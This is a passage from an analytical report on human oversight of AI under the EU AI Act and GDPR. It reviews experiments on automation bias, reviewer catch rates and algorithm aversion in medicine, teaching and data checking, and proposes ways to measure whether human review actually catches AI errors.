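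This seems the better reading, since otherwise "effectively" adds nothing. But it doesn't set a minimum catch rate, because the provider chooses the threshold, which only has to be appropriate to the system's purpose. It also has limited effect on conditions in the deployer's workplace, because Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. The provider must consider deployers' likely training and the context in which they are likely to use the system, but it can't know that a particular hospital will be short of staff in January. A test with rested volunteers might satisfy the provider's duty and still overstate the catch rate on a real ward.

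Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means, and these duties do not apply yet. In the meantime, a cautious provider would document a metric, a threshold and a test result for human oversight. A deployer can ask for these before buying the system.

Laux and Ruschemeier would like the harmonised standards to require providers, and ideally deployers, to keep up with research on how people work with AI. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the gold standard, but expect legislators and standards bodies to be reluctant to accept the cost. Ben Green, who surveyed government policies on human oversight, has proposed that a public agency should have to show that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. Articles 14 and 26 don't require this, so an agency can start using a system without having measured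 how well its reviewers catch errors.

### Assumptions that can survive compliance

An organisation can follow the text of Article 14 and still make mistaken assumptions about what its overseers will do. The EDPS examines several such assumptions in its September 2025 paper, which offers no legal interpretation, and warns that rules based on them may leave the duties of providers and deployers unclear or not detailed enough.

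A system will not necessarily hand difficult cases to a person. Many systems cannot detect when a case is beyond their capabilities, and even one that detects high uncertainty may carry on unless its designers gave it a way to refer the case. The EDPS cites Babylon Health's symptom checker in Britain, where the healthcare regulator raised concerns in 2018 that it had missed serious conditions such as heart attacks. Article 14 requires that overseers can intervene, but does not expressly require the system to request intervention. If an assessment says that "complex cases go to a caseworker", its author should therefore find out what triggers the referral and how many complex cases the trigger misses.

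Another assumption is that people and machines will naturally make up for each other's weaknesses, but the pairing may combine those weaknesses instead. For example, slow reviewers may hold up a fast system and also undo its consistency.

EDPS also disputes the idea that automation doesn't affect human judgement, and experiments on automation bias contradict that idea. It also disputes the idea that operators always have the authority to disagree. When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

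A decision may be automated even if a person supervises it. Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, EDPS advises the deployer to presume that the decisions are automated and design the oversight accordingly. It cites a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced in 2017 to rate people's risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers decided between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating. EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias. The agreement alone does not show that, because the officers may have reached the same view themselves, but the advice is still sensible.

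### When a reviewed decision still counts as automated

Whether a reviewed decision still counts as automated also matters under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which already applies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based "solely on automated processing" of their personal data. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with adequate safeguards, or to which the person has consented. An organisation whose decisions meet none of these exceptions may hope that adding a reviewer will take them outside Article 22.

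The Court of Justice made it harder to rely on human oversight to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR in its ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the Court considered whether the automated score had been decisive for the final decision on the loan. If it had, the score could count as an automated decision even though a person at the lender had both formal and substantive power to decide. They conclude that an organisation can fulfil its oversight duties under the AI Act and still make automated decisions under the GDPR. In an earlier joint opinion, the EU's data protection authorities had suggested that qualified human oversight could ensure compliance with Article 22. Some oversight may still do so, but an organisation cannot assume that it will.

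Evidence that human review meets the AI Act's oversight requirement doesn't show that it passes the SCHUFA test, or vice versa. Oversight under the Act aims to reduce risk, whereas the SCHUFA test concerns how much the score influenced the decision. If a lender's staff correct nine out of ten wrong scores and otherwise follow the score, they remove most of the errors, but a court might still find that the score was decisive in nearly every case. A loan officer who ignores the score and decides by instinct probably makes a human decision, but may well make more mistakes than the software.

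### Which systems, and from when

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I. Or its use can be listed in Annex III, which includes education, credit scoring, asylum and criminal proceedings. The Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

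A system can still be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. Article 14 expressly covers high-risk systems that only provide information or recommendations for human decisions, and it emphasizes automation bias particularly for these systems.

Human review can, however, affect whether a system is classified as high-risk. Under Article 6, an Annex III system escapes high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions. One condition covers systems not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". An example might be software that looks for inconsistencies in marks a teacher has already given. The provider itself decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption, and no authority checks that decision before the system goes on the market. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act does not define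 proper review here, and that Article 14 no longer applies once a system has escaped high-risk status. A provider could therefore rely on the quality of human review to avoid the rules that are supposed to secure it. Such a claim needs the same evidence as any other claim about human review.

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May 2026. The guidelines cover the role of human oversight, among other subjects, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026). The consultation ran until 23 July, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the target for adoption. As of early December, the guidelines still appear to be a draft. Even the final version will not be binding, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements.

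The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before that date. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Late standards were one reason for the delay.

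Some systems will stay outside the rules for longer. A provider that lawfully placed at least one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. A hospital that buys an AI tool in 2029 therefore can't assume from the purchase date that the provider designed it to meet Article 14.

For regulated products, the European Parliament and Council also allow the Commission to limit specific requirements, including those in Articles 9 and 14, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so deployers of these products will still have to assign competent people to oversee them. For machinery, the Commission must instead write the AI requirements into the EU's machinery regulation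 by August 2028.

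## Checking whether reviewers notice wrong outputs

The law sets no minimum catch rate, so an assessor who wants one has to look for measurements. Catch rates are hard to measure in ordinary work because often nobody knows which outputs were wrong until much later, if ever. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers knew which outputs were wrong and recorded what reviewers did with them.

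### How a reliable source loses the reviewer's attention

Much of the early research concerned aviation. In a simulated flight, Linda Skitka's students missed events when their automated aid stayed silent. Skitka worked on the problem with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier. Schlicker and colleagues quote the pair's 1996 account of automation bias, in which the output serves as a shortcut, "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing".

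Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who studied how people work with machines, explained this in 2010 mainly as a matter of attention. People who monitor an automated system usually have other things to do. A source that has been right many times seems to need less watching, so they check it less often or less closely and turn to whatever seems more likely to go wrong. At first this does no harm, because the source is still right, so they get no sign that they are checking less carefully. When an error comes, they may not look at it, or may look without taking it in.

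On this account, a more accurate system should make reviewers worse at catching its remaining errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an earlier review which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

A wrong output can mislead even a reviewer who is checking carefully. A reviewer who sees the proposed answer first tends to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. The reviewer may then notice evidence that fits the answer and overlook evidence that doesn't.

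DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues that seem to show something similar. Doctors treated imaginary patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly or slightly sensitive to a drug. The drug worked equally well in both groups, but the doctors judged it more effective in patients labelled "highly sensitive". In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and the doctors made the same mistake. They had seen the results, so knowing how cases turn out does not necessarily correct a reviewer's trust in a label. The article calls this "professional laziness", but Viñas attributes it partly to a causal illusion, in which people see a causal link between two events where none exists. Hard-working reviewers could also be subject to this illusion.

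### Doctors and a failing heart-sound AI

Schlicker and colleagues tested what happens when an accurate AI system starts making more mistakes while people are using it. The 48 participants (18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors) each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of AI recommendations. The researchers had edited the recommendations, so they knew which ones were wrong. The AI was right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the last. Participants didn't know that the accuracy would fall, and the researchers had told them that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation.

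Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58% of the errors there and missed about 42%. The answer could only be "normal" or "abnormal", so someone who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would have caught 50%.

Harder recordings do not explain the drop. Half of the participants answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, and the accuracy of those first answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks. In the later blocks, their first answers were more accurate than the ones they gave after seeing the recommendation.

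Answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, and the researchers had expected it to help. But in the last block, participants who answered first got 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's recommendation straight away. With only 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, this is weak evidence that answering first does harm, but it is a reason not to assume that answering first helps.

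Only six participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards without prompting that the system had got worse, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust in the system fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, although the system was always wrong by the end. Participants in the group that answered first became less confident in their own first answers before their trust in the AI fell, even though those answers were no less accurate than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the system.

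Participants did override many wrong recommendations, so catching individual errors seems to be different from recognising a malfunction. A hospital that expects its doctors to report a malfunctioning tool needs evidence on whether they would do so, which a high rate of caught errors doesn't provide.

The participants failed at least one of the two tests of success in each of the four blocks. In the first, they scored 81%, compared with 90% for the AI alone. The AI made only one mistake in those ten recordings, while participants averaged nearly two, so they must have rejected at least roughly one in ten of its correct recommendations. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than the unaided baseline.

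The experiment has limits. Participants heard recordings in a quiet room, with no patient to examine and almost no medical history. The AI's performance collapsed within a single session and always in the same order, whereas a real fault might be subtler or come and go. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong, which makes that block harder to interpret. Participants' unaided answers held up there, so the mismatch alone probably didn't cause the drop. A risk assessment shouldn't use the 58% as a catch rate for doctors in general, but it can use the finding that medical training did not protect these participants from a bad recommendation, even when they had already worked out their own answer.

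### Errors that reviewers can see

Reviewers of written records can do much better than that. *For the record*, a review of software that turns clinicians' speech into notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often reads oddly, and a clinician who was in the room knows what was said. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be particularly difficult to spot, because the reader has to recognise that something is absent.

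In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians edited AI-drafted notes. An audit of the 50 drafts found one that recorded a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five physicians removed the entry, and the least experienced left it in. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one error and six physicians. The audit also found six omissions. When the physicians wrote notes on the same cases by hand, they left out the same items 58% of the time, which could mean that the items were unimportant or that the physicians would not have noticed them missing from a draft either. The paper favors the first explanation.

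In a much larger experiment, the catch rate depended strongly on the kind of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a proposed figure, and marked each figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had planted errors modelled on ones that language models had made in the same task.

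| Planted error | Share that participants caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt figure, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions | About 77% |
| Figure that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

Participants could find the first two kinds of error by comparing the figure with the table. To find the third, they had to understand the rules, which appeared at the bottom of every screen. Reviewers like these would miss 18 of 100 errors of the first kind and 69 of 100 errors of the third. A catch rate measured on one tool therefore doesn't apply to another tool with different faults, or to a new version of the same tool if the update fixes only the obvious mistakes.

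Reassuringly, participants who saw three correct figures at the start were no more likely to miss later errors than those who saw three wrong ones. A short run of good outputs did not make them less careful, though months of good outputs might. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, perhaps because people were already trying, or because it was only 75 pence. But when participants had to type in the right value for each figure they rejected, they rejected fewer figures and missed more errors. Even a small amount of extra work seems to make reviewers more inclined to accept an output.

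### Does it matter that the advice comes from a machine?

People who show "automation bias" may be deferring to machines in particular, as the term suggests, or to any answer they are given. Several experiments tried to separate these two explanations by giving people identical advice under different labels.

Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. After making a choice, participants usually received advice labelled as coming from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their minds. The advice was right or wrong at random. The label did not significantly affect how often people in either group changed their answers.

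The cadets did respond to a different label. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when told it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Outside the laboratory, it would often be sensible to rely more on a tested adviser, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A supplier's claim of thorough testing may similarly make reviewers more willing to accept the errors that testing did not remove, as the 96% figure perhaps did for the doctors.

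The paper concludes that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public. The cadets changed their answers only a little over half as often, but this could be because they were better at the task. In the practice rounds, which had no time pressure, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly. The public identified 52%, about what they would get by guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The groups also took part three years apart, in 2022 and 2025.

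Kahn and colleagues count automation bias only when wrong advice contradicts a person's first answer and the person then switches to it. This leaves out cases where the person first made the same mistake as the AI, even though the error would still get through. A catch rate used in a risk assessment has to include these shared mistakes.

In teaching, labelling a mark as the work of an AI did matter, but only for one kind of error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's five answers with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The materials stated which answers were correct, so a teacher could work out the fair mark by counting. For some teachers the fair mark was 8, so the proposed mark was too harsh, and for others it was 2, so the proposed mark was too lenient. Half of the teachers read that a colleague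 had proposed the mark, and half read that an AI had.

When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought the proposal came from a colleague and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

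Teachers did not correct lenient marks well. The average distance from the fair mark was about 1.8 points under the AI label and 1.9 under the human label, compared with 3 points if a teacher had changed nothing. Teachers stayed a long way from the fair mark in all four conditions, even though they only had to count. The AI label added to an existing problem, and an organisation won't solve that problem by having a colleague propose the mark instead.

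Goulas and colleagues think teachers let the harsh marks stand because harshness made the AI seem competent. This explanation is less certain than the main result because the teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own marks, and on average they rated the AI as less able than a human colleague in both situations.

People may also follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, a pattern researchers call selective adherence. In two experiments, participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance together with evidence that contradicted it. They did not follow an algorithm's prediction more than a human expert's in either experiment. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants tended to follow predictions of poor performance when the teacher was from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from a human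 or an algorithm.

Selective adherence is worse in a safeguard than a uniformly low catch rate. If a system underrates applicants from one group and reviewers find those low ratings believable, they will correct the errors that hurt other applicants and leave the discriminatory ones in place, which an average catch rate would not show.

### Rejecting outputs that were right

People also reject good advice from machines, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes it as the opposite of automation bias, because it makes decisions worse through too little compliance rather than too much. It can be just as dangerous. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under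 extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

In a milder case from the emissions experiment, one of the correct figures looked wrong to anyone who did not know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants judged it correctly. A lack of knowledge can therefore lead reviewers to introduce errors as well as miss them.

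Beck and colleagues also asked some participants about their attitudes to AI a week before the task. The sceptics caught more errors than the enthusiasts and wrongly rejected more correct figures, but were more accurate overall. The researchers suggest that organisations measure such attitudes when choosing reviewers. However, they scored only the last seven tables, four of which contained errors, so a participant who rejected everything would have got 57% right, not far below the actual average of about 67%. If a tool were wrong in only 5% of cases, equally strict reviewers would have far fewer errors to catch and far more correct outputs to wrongly reject, so the sceptics might well be less accurate than the enthusiasts.

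People who underuse AI advice do not necessarily check it more carefully. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, chiefly because they were overconfident about their own information. But they still put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

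### When people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the arrangements it covered, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, a setup close to human review.

They expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23), so the combinations did not reach synergy. The results varied widely between experiments.

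Much of the variation depended on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, adding people made things worse than leaving the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier set of experiments that used the same interface for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
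|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Their suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to overrule. This casts doubt on a common assumption in risk assessments, that adding a human check to a very accurate tool must make it safer than the tool alone.

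The heart-sound experiment is an exception to the more encouraging half of the finding. In the last three blocks, participants were better than the AI but did worse with its help than without it, possibly because the AI had started well and then deteriorated while they still believed it was 96% accurate. Being better than the AI probably helps only if reviewers have some idea that they are better.

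Vaccaro and colleagues searched for studies published up to June 2023, and newer work has questioned how widely their pessimistic findings apply. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only 10 had told participants the right answers in any condition. Results were somewhat better in those conditions, with an estimated g of 0.12, compared with −0.17 where people got no feedback. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero, and none of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so feedback may not be the cause. Still, it is fair to object that many of these experiments gave people no chance to learn when the AI was unreliable. How much this objection helps an organisation depends on whether its own reviewers ever find out that they were wrong. A loan officer,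 for example, never sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) report a less hopeful result in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*. They compared teams that assessed whether social science research could be reproduced, and found that people who used AI did better than teams led by AI, but no better than people without AI.

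In medicine, some of the strongest evidence favours using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews randomised trials in which AI support helped doctors find more disease. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, doctors using AI detected 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. The studies that found harm were smaller or had weaker designs, and Sánchez concludes that they don't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

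Still, the harmful effects in those studies include a sharp fall in readers' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was wrong. This is compatible with the trials' good results, since an aid can raise average performance while making people worse where it fails, as it did in Skitka's flight simulation. A hospital deciding whether to introduce the AI should care most about the average. But the average doesn't support listing "a radiologist reviews every image" in its risk assessment as protection against the AI's errors.

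### Asking for results on wrong outputs

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to decide 1,000 applications, and the software gets 950 right. Two teams of caseworkers review the same decisions and replace each wrong decision they reject with the right one.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions caught, out of 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Correct decisions wrongly rejected, out of 950 | 0 | 30 |
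| Final decisions that are right, out of 1,000 | 960 | 960 |
| **Accuracy after review** | **96%** | **96%** |
| **Catch rate** | **20%** | **80%** |

Both teams are 96% accurate, but Team A lets 40 of the software's errors through, while Team B lets 10 through and adds 30 of its own. A third team that approved everything without reading it would still be 95% accurate.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. If e is the software's error rate, c the catch rate and f the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly reject, then

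accuracy after review = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e × c

If the software is wrong 5% of the time, raising the reviewers' catch rate from zero to 100% changes the overall figure by at most five percentage points. The overall figure therefore becomes a weaker measure of the reviewers as the software improves.

An assessor should therefore ask how many wrong outputs reviewers caught and how many correct ones they rejected, and out of how many in each case. The answers should be counts, because percentages can hide how few errors a test contained. A pilot with 200 outputs from this software would include only about ten wrong decisions. If reviewers caught seven of the ten, the true catch rate could plausibly be anything from about 35% to 93%. To get a useful estimate, the agency would need a much longer pilot or a test set with more known errors. However, reviewers who see an error in every third case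 of a test set may be more alert than they would be in ordinary work.

The agency should also break the wrong outputs down by type. The experiments suggest separating errors visible on the page from errors that reviewers can notice only if they know the rules, and decisions that are too harsh from those that are too lenient. If the software might treat some groups of applicants unfairly, the agency needs a catch rate for each group, and a small pilot will again contain too few errors to measure this.

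Lastly, an assessor should ask whether the same people also did the task without seeing the software's decisions. If caseworkers get 45 of the 50 difficult applications right unaided but only 10 right when they see the software's answers, they have the necessary knowledge, and the agency should look at how it presents the cases. If they get only 10 right either way, presenting the cases better is unlikely to help much.

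## Checking whether reviewers know enough and are free to disagree

Caseworkers who do as badly without the software's answers as with them don't know enough to correct the software. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign overseers with the necessary competence and authority, but doesn't define how much of either is enough. Researchers have studied competence fairly directly by giving the same wrong outputs to people with different amounts of experience. Authority is harder to assess because a reviewer who is formally free to reject an output may still expect to suffer for doing so.

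### Experience and wrong advice

The clearest comparison comes from breast imaging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system, but the researchers had simulated it. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

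| Radiologists | Rated correctly after a correct suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion | Rated correctly overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 71% |

The 20%, 25% and 46% are catch rates. Of the 12 wrong suggestions, the least experienced radiologists corrected between two and three on average, and the most experienced between five and six. The last column weights the previous two by the shares of wrong and correct suggestions in the 40-mammogram test. The suggestions alone were right 70% of the time, so by this calculation the two less experienced groups made the ratings worse, and the most experienced group barely improved them. All three groups also changed about one in five correct suggestions, so a pilot with an accurate system would show little difference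 between them.

These catch rates shouldn't go into a risk assessment for a real screening programme. As Sánchez points out, 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and no patient depended on the answers. Diagnostic Imaging adds that the researchers had no comparison with radiologists working without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may simply have been hard to rate. The order of the three groups is more informative than the exact figures.

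*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does have an unaided baseline, since its nine readers each looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. With so few readers this is weak evidence, but because the two groups did equally well on these scans without the AI, it suggests that a good unaided score doesn't guarantee that someone will resist bad advice.

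In both studies, experience helped reviewers resist false alarms. In the mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely to follow a suggestion that made the mammogram look worse than it was. Professionals may be more vulnerable when the AI overlooks something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten readers from the British breast-screening service, who examined 60 cases. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% alone and 39% with the AI's prompts. The researchers had deliberately filled the set with AI errors, so the size of the drop may not carry over to ordinary screening. But these readers evidently knew how to find most of the cancers they missed with the prompts.

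In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents, who are doctors in training, read descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and recommended what to do next. Residents in their first three years chose the right course in 77.3% of cases when the estimates were accurate, but only 45.3% when they were misleading. Residents in their last two years hardly changed, at 90.7% and 89.3%. In the cases that were cancer, falsely reassuring estimates cut the junior residents' score from 92% to 48%.

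The senior residents did much better than even the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, probably because their task was easier. The description already listed the findings, so they didn't have to find anything in an image. The misleading estimates were also far off, by 33 to 80 percentage points. All the senior residents had completed a rotation in breast imaging, so the study can't separate the effect of that rotation from the effect of extra years in radiology.

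If a hospital tests a tool with consultants but puts first-year residents in charge of it at night, the consultants' catch rate doesn't apply to the night shift.

### Training people about AI

Organisations often respond to this problem with a course on AI, but such a course doesn't teach reviewers how to read a mammogram. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

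The physicians given flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. These scores cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three, they lowered scores on the flawed cases by about 28 points. Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

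This trial shows that the AI training course did not fully protect the physicians who took it, but it isn't evidence that such training doesn't work. All 44 physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show how untrained physicians would have done. They might have lost 10 points or 30.

### When the system is better than the reviewer

More expertise may still not be enough if the system is better at the task than anyone available to review it. Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a reviewer working alone would be right in 80, and their mistakes are unrelated:

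| | Reviewer would be right | Reviewer would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | 72 | 18 |
| **System is wrong** | 8 | 2 |

The reviewer and the system disagree in 26 cases, and the system is right in 18 of them. A reviewer who always insists on their own answer catches 8 of the system's 10 errors but also overturns those 18 correct answers, so only 80% of the final answers are right.

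Overriding helps only if the reviewer can tell which disagreements are the system's errors. Suppose the reviewer feels certain in half of the 8 cases where the system is wrong and the reviewer is right, but in only a tenth of the 18 cases where the system is right and the reviewer is wrong. If the reviewer overrides only when certain, they correct 4 errors and introduce about 2, so about 92% of the final answers are right. This is more accurate than overriding in every disagreement, even though the catch rate falls from 80% to 40%.

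If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, review improves on the system alone only when

catch rate ÷ false rejection rate > (1 − error rate) ÷ error rate

For a system that is wrong 10% of the time, the right-hand side, which is the threshold the reviewer's ratio must exceed, is 9. The stubborn reviewer's ratio is 80% to 20%, or 4, which is too low, while the selective reviewer's is 40% to 2%, or 20, which is high enough. The threshold rises quickly as systems improve. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, the ratio has to exceed 99, so a reviewer who catches half of the errors must reject fewer than about one in 200 correct outputs. If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a false rejection, the threshold for the system that is wrong 10% of the time drops from 9 to 0.9, and even the stubborn reviewer is worth having.

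Assuming that mistakes are unrelated makes the reviewer look more useful, because some cases, such as a blurred scan, are hard for both the reviewer and the system. If the reviewer is still right in 80 cases overall but in only 4 of the system's 10 errors, the two disagree 18 times and the reviewer is right in just 4 of those. The most useful reviewer may therefore be someone who has information the system lacks, even if that person is less accurate on average. For example, a nurse who knows that a patient started a new drug yesterday can be quite certain that the system has made a particular error.

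In medical diagnosis, the gap between system and reviewer can already be much wider than 90 to 80, at least in simulations. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system, MAI-DxO, decides step by step what to ask about the patient and which tests to order. MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them.

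Those cases were highly unusual, so the physicians' low scores are not surprising. But on a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. If the system's mistakes and a physician's were unrelated, exactly one of them would be right in about 52 of every 100 such cases, and the system would be the one that was right in 42 of those. So a physician with no special reason to think the system was wrong would do better to defer to it.

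Microsoft tested individual physicians rather than specialist teams, and the simulation could not show whether patients would fare better. Microsoft also compared the physicians with the system instead of having them review its output, so the results show how demanding the reviewer's job would be but not how often reviewers would catch the system's errors. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital, in which researchers will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones.

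An earlier trial did pair physicians with a stronger model. Sánchez recounts that researchers gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let a randomly chosen half use GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggest that physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted those ideas, but the trial did not test these explanations. GPT-4 is now old, but newer models won't remove the problem if physicians can't tell when to accept their suggestions.

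### Judging the tool without the clinician

The legal scholar Nicholson Price thinks regulators should stop relying on clinicians to catch an algorithm's mistakes. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises his argument that hospitals and US regulators make clinicians the last safeguard, although most have neither the expertise nor the time for the job. Price expects more teaching about AI in medical schools to help, but he thinks automation bias and rushed working conditions will remain.

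In the short term, he wants hospitals to give clinicians clear, limited oversight roles, with training and support. In the long term, he wants developers and regulators to test medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to audit random samples of its output once it is in use. Another of his reasons is access to care, since a tool that is safe only when a specialist oversees it is of little use to a clinic without one.

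For some tasks, an AI system can be tested without a human reviewer. Sánchez describes a trial of a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its reading. Among 900 people, it correctly identified 87.2% of those with the disease and 90.7% of those without it. A risk assessment can use these numbers without assuming anything about who reviews the result or how alert they are.

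Individual review can also miss a failure that testing would reveal. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge the model's overall performance. This supports Price's doubts about relying on clinicians, but it also shows that his alternative depends on somebody doing the tests, which he admits many smaller hospitals can't afford.

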